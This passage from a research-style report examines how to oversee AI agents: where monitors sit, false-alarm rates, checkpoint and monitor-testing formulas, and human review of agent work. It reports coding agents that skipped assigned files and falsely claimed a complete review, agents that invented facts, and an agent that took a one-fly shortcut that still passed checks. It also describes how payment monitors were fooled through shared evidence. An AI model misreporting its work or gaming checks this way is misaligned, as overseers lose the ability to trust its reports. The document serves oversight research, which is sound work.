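|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

On the terminal tasks, Scout gained seven or eight tasks over a single attempt. On the software tasks, it beat Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which may explain the difference.

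Choosing among attempts requires several runs instead of one, and it works only if the rejected attempts have no lasting effects. An agent can repair a program five times in separate sandboxes and keep the best version, but it can't do this with payments because the rejected ones would already have been sent.

### At hand-over

At hand-over, a monitor can inspect the work itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it, which may be false. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the skipped files.

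Wang and colleagues also asked which checks would have reached the 95 failed runs they studied. For each run, Claude listed every type of check that could have seen the error and reached the part of the system it affected:

| Check | What it reads | Failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Evidence that the agent did not use | 74% |
| Task contract | The goal, limits and required evidence, fixed before work starts | 67% |
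| Re-checking the environment | The actual state of files, web pages or services | 43% |
| Stall rule | Signs that the agent is repeating itself or making no progress | 40% |
| Record of sources | Where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Tests | Whether the result meets set conditions | 21% |

These percentages are judgements based on records; nobody added the checks and ran the agents again. The 74% figure depends on the judge recognising the significance of the unused evidence, and the judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment often missed the failure even with the full log. A judge only detects problems, so something else has to stop or repair the work. Almost none of the runs touched an outside system, so the figures are weak evidence about checks that protect one, such as payment limits.

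If we count only the most direct check for each run, a record of sources moves into first place, with 20 runs, and the independent judge falls to 11. Many of those 20 runs contained invented facts, which a rule against storing any claim without a source would have rejected.

A task contract does little unless a monitor enforces it. The contract states the result the user wants, the actions the agent may take and the evidence the agent must provide. It stays the same when the agent changes its plan, so monitors in every position can take from it the requirements that raised recall in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

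### In the system that receives the result

The last system that could catch a failure often belongs to someone else. An airline's booking system can reject a fare that breaks its rules, but it will accept a valid booking for the wrong day.

A check in this position is well suited to catching duplicate requests. An agent that gets no confirmation of a payment may send it again, and only the bank knows whether the first one arrived. If both requests carry the same identifier, the bank can ignore the second. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, attaching such an identifier to every request that changes data cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

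These checks require little work from the agent's operator, but the operator can't choose what they read and may never hear about a rejection. For example, the Philadelphia police site marked Claude's false tip as spam, but this didn't alert Anthropic.

### How much real-time detection does a task need?

Partnership on AI's framework, published in September 2025, calls for more real-time detection when the stakes are higher, the actions are harder to undo, and the agent's design gives it more freedom. Stakes are high if the agent can reach sensitive personal or financial data, change critical code, or affect someone's health, and low for tasks like scheduling or writing CVs.

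For a large payment, this rule works better than placing monitors by visibility delay. The failure is visible almost immediately, but only a check before the payment could prevent the loss.

For a quiet failure, visibility delay is the better guide. In the invented comparison of four tasks, the market study had the highest expected loss because its errors influenced spending for a month, even though Partnership on AI counts summarising as low-stakes work. Real-time monitoring might miss such errors, since an agent that misreads a source can look normal at every step. A monitor that compares the study's claims with its sources at hand-over would be more likely to catch them. A supervisor can use the framework to decide how much protection an action needs, and the visibility delay to decide where a new check would reveal the failure sooner.

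Both approaches depend on usable records. Another Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity of current deployments.

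### False alarms

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who have to respond.

False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Half of the runs in Zhao and colleagues' monitor experiment had failed, and the monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. If a similar monitor flagged 28.8% of failing runs and 2.5% of successful ones, then in 1,000 runs with 50 failures it would catch about 14 failures and raise about 24 false alarms. Only 38% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 82% in the experiment.

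False alarms also accumulate within a run. If a monitor checks 27 steps and has an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each, it would interrupt about half of all sound runs. The real share is probably lower, because a monitor that raises a false alarm at one step is likely to raise another at the next.

A monitor can cause a failure by interrupting the agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor that predicted failures well still lowered the agent's success rate, because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Rerunning a test or printing the current directory is a safer first response to a warning than ending the run.

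A monitor can also give the agent time to correct itself. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts went on for 12. Waiting about five steps before raising an alarm would avoid many needless ones, but the monitor shouldn't wait if the agent is about to do something irreversible.

### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same failures as the first. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that each monitor misses a failure, then

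$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(M_1) \times \Pr(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of failures, so the second monitor catches another 16 in every hundred. If the second monitor misses 80% of the failures the first one missed, both miss 16%, and the second catches only another 4 in every hundred. A developer therefore needs to know what share of the first monitor's misses the second one catches, which can't be calculated from the second monitor's overall accuracy.

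Using a different model for the monitor doesn't guarantee independence, because the agent and the monitor may both get the same wrong answer from the same outdated web page. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors involved a shared source of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted the monitors' votes at the same level of safety.

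In the billing example, a second model that reads the same instructions the agent misunderstood would probably approve the wrong rounding rule. A monitor that reads the customers' contracts, which the agent never used, would have a better chance of catching the error.

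## How often should an agent's work be verified and saved?

A monitor that catches the wrong rounding rule helps most if somebody still has a checkpoint, a copy of the program saved before the mistake. Going back to it throws away all the work done since, so longer gaps between checkpoints mean losing more work when something goes wrong, while shorter gaps mean spending more time on saving even when nothing does. Engineers who run large computers have studied this trade-off for fifty years, and their formulas are a useful starting point for agents. However, the formulas assume that a restart removes the error, which is often false for agents.

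### Errors that announce themselves

Some errors, such as crashes, stop the work at once. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) worked out how often to save work to guard against them. Suppose an agent repeatedly works for $W$ minutes and then spends $C$ minutes saving, and that errors occur randomly at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute.

Saving costs $C/W$ minutes per minute of work. An error is equally likely to strike at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval, or $W/2$ minutes. The total loss per minute of work is roughly

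$$\frac{C}{W} + \frac{\lambda W}{2}$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$W = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}$$

With one error per 600 minutes and 2 minutes per save, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 600} \approx 49$ minutes, and the agent loses about 8% of its time. Young's example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

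The estimate of the error rate doesn't have to be exact. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the calculated interval is double or half the best one, which raises the loss by only a quarter, from 8.2% to 10.2% in this example. But the simple model works only when the time between errors is long compared with the time a save takes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, simulated a system with five-minute saves. The simple model worked well with one failure a day but not at all with one every 15 minutes.

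### Silent errors

After a silent error, the agent keeps working until a check reveals the problem. It then loses all its work since the last verified save, including the work it did before the error, which a loud error would also have lost, and everything it built on the error afterwards.

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, therefore add a verification before each save, at a cost of $V$ minutes, and count a loss of $W$ per error instead of $W/2$:

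$$\frac{C+V}{W} + \lambda W \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = \sqrt{\frac{C+V}{\lambda}}$$

If saving and verifying take 2 minutes together, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 600} \approx 35$ minutes. Putting $C+V$ into Young's formula would give 49 minutes, which is too long. If a more thorough check brought the combined time to 4 minutes, the best interval would be 49 minutes.

The survey also covers cases with both loud and silent errors, and quick extra checks between saves. In the table, each kind of error occurs once every 600 minutes.

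| Situation | Cost | Best interval between saves | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud errors only | Save: 2 minutes | 49 minutes | 8.2% |
| Silent errors only | Save and check: 2 minutes together | 35 minutes | 11.5% |
| Both kinds | Save and check: 2 minutes together | 28 minutes | 14.1% |
| Silent errors, with two extra checks between saves | Save: 1.8 minutes; each check: 0.2 minutes | 46 minutes, with a check about every 15 | 10.3% |

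The two extra checks are worthwhile if a check takes no more than a third as long as a save. For agents, the check is often slower, since saving a folder of code takes seconds and a full set of tests can take much longer. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) recommends several saves per check in that case. When a check fails, the operator works back through the saves to find the latest clean one.

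Equal intervals also make sense only if errors are equally likely throughout. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) drops this assumption for checks by a user. Its method works backwards from the end of an agent's plan. It weighs the time the user needs to confirm the work, find an error and correct it, plus the time the agent needs to redo later steps. In one example, it is best to check after the second, third and fifth states.

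### Do the formulas predict what agents do?

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the silent-error formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. It got about 4.9% of the steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly.

In the main test, a program checked the work after every block of steps. If a block contained an error, the model redid the block from the last good result. The researchers counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps. Before the test, they predicted which block length would give the lowest total for each of these values.

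| Price of a check, in steps | Simple formula | Exact formula | Cheapest block length tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 steps | 4.0 steps | 4 steps |
| 4 | 9.0 steps | 7.1 steps | 8 steps |
| 16 | 18.1 steps | 11.6 steps | 16 steps |

The forecasts were right at all three prices, although at the highest price the exact formula predicts almost the same cost for blocks of 8 and 16 steps. The task suited the theory unusually well, because a program could verify each block perfectly and a second attempt usually fixed the error.

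Young's formula for loud errors worked less well with a coding agent. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) interrupted GPT-5.4 partway through 12 software repairs and compared recovery times with and without a particular checkpoint, counting the 4.4 seconds needed to create the checkpoint.

The first checkpoint protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work and saved no measurable time. Young's formula assumes that a computer must repeat all the lost work, but an agent works out the solution again and may reach it faster. The runs had only three or four steps, with about three-quarters of the work in the first, so later checkpoints could save more time in longer tasks. For short repairs, one checkpoint after the first time-consuming step provided nearly all the benefit.

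### When a check misses most faults

The silent-error formula assumes that a check never misses an error. Suppose instead that each check catches a given fault 30% of the time, about the same as the best recall of the terminal-run monitor in the previous section. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching the fault within $n$ checks is

$$1 - 0.7^n$$

Eight checks have a 94.2% chance of catching the fault and nine have a 96.0% chance, so passing 95% takes nine checks. At one check every 35 minutes, nine checks span more than five hours of work. If the ninth check is the first to catch the fault, the previous eight saves all contain it, and the agent has to return to the save before those eight. The operator therefore needs to keep at least the last nine saves.

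Intervals should also be shorter when checks are weak. A fault now goes undetected for $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ intervals on average, so each fault wastes $W/0.3$ minutes. The best interval falls from 35 minutes to $\sqrt{0.3 \times 1200} \approx 19$, and the share of time lost rises from 11.5% to 21%.

Aupy and colleagues also studied errors that show up on their own after a random delay. If the operator keeps every save and can tell when the error began, the delay doesn't change the best interval between saves, because each error adds that delay to the lost time however often the agent saves. The delay does determine how many saves to keep.

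Suppose visibility delay and notice delay together average 100 minutes, with the same chance of discovery in each minute, and the agent saves every 51 minutes. The chance that none of the last $k$ saves is clean when the error comes to light is at most

$$e^{-(k-1) \times 51/100}$$

The limit is 36% with three saves and just under 5% with seven. For quiet errors, keeping old saves is therefore more valuable than saving often.

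### Why repeated checks are seldom independent

The figure of nine checks holds only if each check has an independent chance of catching the fault. Rerunning the billing program's tests doesn't meet this condition, because tests that miss the rounding error on the first run will miss it on every rerun.

An average catch rate doesn't show whether repeating a check will catch more faults. If a check always catches the same 30% of faults and never catches the other 70%, running it nine times still catches only 30%. Nine runs would catch about 96% if each run had an independent 30% chance of catching each fault.

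Asking a language model the same question several times has a similar weakness. *VeriHarness* (2026) reports that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, though when they disagree, the disagreement often reveals a correct alternative. An operator can plant faults and measure how many the whole series of checks catches, which avoids assuming that the checks are independent.

Independence can also fail in a way that helps the operator, because some errors get easier to detect as they spread. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a check always catches an error by the time it is $D$ steps old, counting the step where it began. Under this assumption, two saves are enough.

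If $D$ is 5, the program runs in blocks of four steps, with a check and a save after each block. When a check passes, the save from the end of the previous block must be free of errors, since any error in it would be at least five steps old. The newest save may still contain a recent error. When a check fails, the program goes back to the older save.

This works only if the delay has a known upper limit. In the wrong-directory run, git was certain to reject the files when the agent tried to register them. Nobody knows a similar limit for faults in accepted code, some of which stay hidden for years.

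### When a restart repeats the mistake

The formulas treat errors as random, so a second attempt has the usual chance of success. If the mistake is in the agent's plan, restoring an earlier state restores the plan too.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have rescued each one. It would have in 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. For example, some agents received a garbled version of the user's question from the agent managing them, and after a restart they would have answered the wrong question again. In the other four runs, the fault had spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's own state doesn't fix.

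Claude made these judgements from the logs, and nobody restarted the agents to test them. The 35 may be too high, because an agent can also repeat a mistake that isn't in its plan. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, so a retry at a difficult point is more likely to fail than average. Young similarly noticed in 1974 that computer failures came in clusters because people wrongly believed they had fixed the cause.

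If an agent fails the same check again after a restart, the operator should suspect the plan or the brief and correct it before trying a third time. With one random error per 600 minutes, a repeated 35-minute interval has only about a 6% chance of containing a new one. The agent may also need to know what went wrong. Wang and colleagues describe AgentRewind, a system that restores an agent's context and environment together and gives the agent information about the failed attempt.

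### Payments, messages and other outside effects

Almost none of Wang and colleagues' runs touched an outside system. Restoring a saved state would probably suffice less often for agents that send messages or money, because it doesn't undo their effects on outside systems.

A regular schedule is unsuitable for checking actions such as payments. If an agent verifies its work every 35 minutes and sends a payment 20 minutes after the last check, the payment depends on 20 minutes of unverified work. The agent needs an extra check just before the payment. If outgoing payments wait in a queue, one careful check can cover a day's payments.

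Saving an agent's state right after it makes a payment helps prevent it from paying again after a restore. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks in which this kind of double payment happened. Some newer systems keep a separate log of irreversible actions that survives a restore. When the agent reaches the same action again, the system returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

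If the connection fails during a payment, the log may not show whether the payment went through. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials, so the agent should check with the bank before retrying.

Some systems also record a compensating action for each outside change, such as a refund for a payment, and carry it out when the agent returns to an earlier state. But compensation can fail, and it can't undo the effects of a message someone has already read.

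### How often to test the monitors

All these schedules depend on the checks still working. A monitor that has stopped running raises no alarms, so its output looks the same as when the agent makes no mistakes. This is why the 67 checks in Wu's system that ran empty code went unnoticed.

Aviation uses a method called reliability-centred maintenance (RCM), which F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines set out in a 1978 book sponsored by the US Department of Defense. It distinguishes evident failures, which the crew notices in normal operation, from hidden failures, which nobody notices until they need the broken part. A flat tyre is an evident failure, while a dead battery in a smoke alarm is a hidden one. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) describes dealing with hidden failures as a key to reliability in factories too.

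The usual remedy for a hidden failure is a regular test. Suppose a monitor runs for an average of $M$ days before it dies, and someone tests it every $T$ days and repairs it if necessary. The chance that it dies between two tests is about $T/M$. When it does, it is out of action for half the interval on average, so its share of downtime is

$$U \approx \frac{T}{M} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{T}{2M} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 2 \times U \times M$$

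Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)* gives the same formula for equipment such as fire-suppression systems and standby generators. If a monitor fails every 200 days on average and 2% downtime is acceptable, the interval between checks is $2 \times 0.02 \times 200 = 8$ days.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how often the agent needs the monitor. If the agent makes one serious mistake every 50 days, independently of whether the monitor is working, a mistake will happen while the monitor is down about once every 2,500 days, or nearly seven years.

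The operator can also work out the interval from costs. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis* lists the inputs, which include the cost of a test, $c$, and the cost of a failure that happens while the protection is down, $L$. If $A$ is the average number of days between the agent's serious mistakes, the cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{T}{2M} \times \frac{L}{A} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2cMA}{L}}$$

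This has the same form as Young's formula, with tests in place of saves. If a test costs $20 and an unguarded mistake costs $10,000, the best interval is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6$ days, assuming a working monitor would prevent every such mistake. If it would prevent only 30% of them, the best interval is between 11 and 12 days, because fewer additional mistakes get through when a weak monitor fails.

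A new monitor has no failure history, so the operator has to start with a cautious guess. If the monitor has passed every test for 100 days, its true average life could still be as short as 33 days, at the usual 95% confidence level. To keep downtime to 2%, the operator would then need to test it every 1.3 days. The operator can test less often as evidence accumulates.

A useful test has to cover every step from the fault to the person who should be alerted. Confirming that the monitor's program is running would not have revealed Wu's empty checks or the quiet-hours filter that blocked the system's emergency alerts. A better test is to plant a harmless fault and confirm that the right person receives the alarm. If the test runs at a fixed time, a missing alarm makes the monitor's hidden failure evident.

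Checkpoints need the same treatment, since a damaged backup also goes unnoticed until somebody needs it. The operator can test one by restoring it to a separate machine and checking that the agent can continue from there.

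## When should people review, and what should they be shown?

Monitors and checkpoints leave some decisions to people, such as whether an unusual payment is right or whether a program does what a contract requires. Reviewers have limited time, and a review can fail if it comes too late or the reviewer sees the wrong evidence.

### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | Failures it can catch | Time the reviewer has |
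|---|---|---|
| Setting limits before a run | Actions that someone foresaw, such as paying an unknown supplier | Plenty, since nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Approving an action | A harmful action, if the request shows what it will do | As long as the agent waits |
| Watching a run | Loops, error messages, obvious departures from the task | The fix window |
| Examining results later | False claims, wrong methods, faults in finished work | Until someone relies on the work |

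*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for methods that act before or during operation, and "oversight" mainly for later review and governance. Only control can prevent a failure, while later review can detect it, repair it or discourage the next one. Most other writers use "oversight" to cover prevention, detection, repair and deterrence.

Among the security mechanisms classified in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only approval makes the agent wait for a person. Someone watching a run has much less time. In Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, the median fix window was one step and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, those are ten seconds and four and a half minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. That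 includes getting the agent to write the code, but even half of it is longer than the median failed run. A person watching live can stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed command, but will rarely work out in time that a calculation is wrong.

Setting limits in advance avoids the time problem but requires foresight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants set most rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then explicitly approved most of the overreach.

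Limits can still reduce the number of bad actions that reach a person. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents. The supervision method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

### How often people approve requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

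Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

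Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task than with a long series of small ones. However, the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch flawed plans, because someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. Another 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

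Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the request gave users too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

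Scrutiny can also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev collection to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of their reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

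Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their number of comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality.

### Why people who checked still missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some had deliberately skipped checking, while others realised only afterwards that they had accepted work without evaluating it. The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

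| Task | Silent defect | Test that would expose it | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | One class starts as another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | One person attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading in the list | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
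| Build a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request appears further down | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same label in mixed case | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant's confidence was 4 or 5.

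The researchers distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants often had the first two without the third. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the charges task, the defect shows only when a test includes a refund. Rerunning an example without a refund gives the right answer every time, and a new test with a cancelled charge also passes because the code handles cancellations correctly.

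The researchers overstate the problem when they summarize that participants never produced the revealing evidence. Participants produced it in 35 cases. They misread it in five of these and understood it in the other 30, and they fixed the defect in 26 of those 30. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it, but were useful mainly for comparing a person with their own usual level. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate a missed defect.

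Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, by which time they had seen how their earlier solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better suited to the task. A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-of-11 result comes from only six people.

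The 39% isn't a general detection rate for code review, because the researchers chose the defects and the tasks were short. The result also depends heavily on which defects they chose, as the large differences between tasks show.

### What reviewers should see

A reviewer needs evidence that could prove the work wrong, and a complete log is an inefficient way to provide it. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while answering a question about US presidents' birthplaces. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at 240 words a minute.

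*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the standard list of steps long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed a log that showed three items added to a food order, though the agent had added only two.

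The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished runs. Participants found the most errors with a display built around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had looked reasonable.

The final design listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

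Listing the requirements therefore saves time, but the reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's account. For the food order, that evidence is the basket itself. For a permission request, Salerno and colleagues recommend showing the consequences of the action and whether the user can undo it.

### Auditing, watching and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The results fell within the accepted range, so the researchers found the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had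 produced them.

Another task was to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so a reviewer can quickly spot a mistake if the two lines rise and fall together. But smaller errors may not be visible in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

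Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team didn't watch its agents continuously and examined their runs afterwards. So the plot is better evidence for what a quick check should look like than for whether people can keep up with a running agent.

The team also debated steering, which means guiding an agent before it starts. Short instructions left the agent to choose the method, while writing detailed ones meant doing some of the scientific work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run. An instruction to average each fly separately would have ruled out the shortcut in the speed task, but someone would have had to anticipate the shortcut.

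### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve a long stream of actions get tired and stop looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose skill and no longer follow what is happening. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Finally, developers who treat approvals as a sign of success in training may reward agents for producing work that is easy to approve.

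Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The evidence for a loss of skill is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, so losing skill would matter. But people with more experience using agents did no worse than others, and the study didn't follow anyone over time. None of the studies in this section tests whether approvals make later agents harder to oversee.

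Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also answer several objections. One is that better tools will solve the problem, and they reply that tools are necessary but not enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are consistent with that reply, since their display saved time without making people more accurate. Another objection is that people will adapt. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved between rounds, which gives this some support. But they learned within the session which of their solutions had failed, and reviewers don't get that feedback when their mistakes surface months later.

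Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose several remedies:

- Reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's.
- Reviewers assess related actions together, as a batch.
- Organisations plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and take breaks.
- Nobody approves work from which they stand to benefit.

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on people who oversee agents.

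### Three review schedules

The schedules below apply the classification by delay and visibility to three invented cases. Nobody has tested them as policy.

| | Irreversible payment | Rounding rule in a billing program | Hospital model with normal metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the run** | Finance sets a list of payees and a spending limit | The program's maintainer works out a difficult invoice by hand | A data specialist and a doctor agree how to split the patients |
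| **Who looks** | A finance employee who didn't request the payment | The maintainer, then someone in accounts | The same specialist and doctor, who didn't build the pipeline |
| **When** | Before the money leaves | Before merging, at the first invoice run, and after one and six months | After the first training run, before use, and when confirmed diagnoses arrive |
| **Evidence** | The original invoice, the order and the bank details on file | Customers' contracts and real invoices | Raw patient records, counts at each stage, and a test with a known answer |
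| **What triggers a second look** | A new payee, changed bank details, an unusual amount or a repeated request | A disputed invoice, a new type of contract or a later fix to the same file | A surprisingly good score, a change in the source data or a drop for one group of patients |

The payment waits in a queue, and the employee checks the queued payments in one batch each day before any money is sent. Small regular payments to known suppliers can skip this check if they are under the preset limits, which keeps the batch small enough to read carefully. If a payment sets off any trigger, a second employee reviews it from the original documents without seeing the first decision. A manager can occasionally add a false invoice that the system will never pay, to test whether the reviewer catches it.

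For the rounding rule, the maintainer might choose a charge of \$12.345, which becomes \$12.35 if the contract rounds half cents up and \$12.34 if it rounds them to the nearest even cent. Working this out before reading the code keeps the agent's answer from influencing the maintainer's. Someone in accounts does the later checks, comparing invoices with contracts instead of rereading the code. The six-month check is needed because some faults appear only with an unusual customer or transaction.

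**The hospital model** looks accurate because of data leakage: some patients appear in both the training and the test data. Waiting for confirmed diagnoses would take six months, but a test with a known answer can reveal the leak on the first day. The specialist gives each patient a random diagnosis, with both answers equally likely, keeps it the same for all of that patient's visits, and retrains the model. There is nothing real left to learn, so a sound pipeline should score about 50%. In the earlier example, 30% of the test visits came from patients the model had already seen. If it still gets 98% of those right, the score is

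$$0.3 \times 98\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 64.4\%$$

A score this far above 50% shows that the model is recognising patients. The test won't find every fault, so the specialist and the doctor also trace a few records from the hospital's database to the final prediction. They review again when the confirmed diagnoses arrive.

### What later review costs

Reviewing results later is often worthwhile, since people reading the output found most of the silent incidents in Wu's assistant. But it takes time, and the work may have to wait for a reviewer. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in later ones. They think this is probably because requests waited longer in the queue, not because inspections took longer.

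Reviewers also lose context while they wait. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said that after missing a point in a run, "it's hard for me to go back". Asking the agent for an explanation later is a poor substitute because its account can be incomplete or wrong, as Passi and Singh warn. A short hand-over note would help if someone writes it while the evidence is fresh. It should state what the user asked for, what the agent assumed and what nobody checked.

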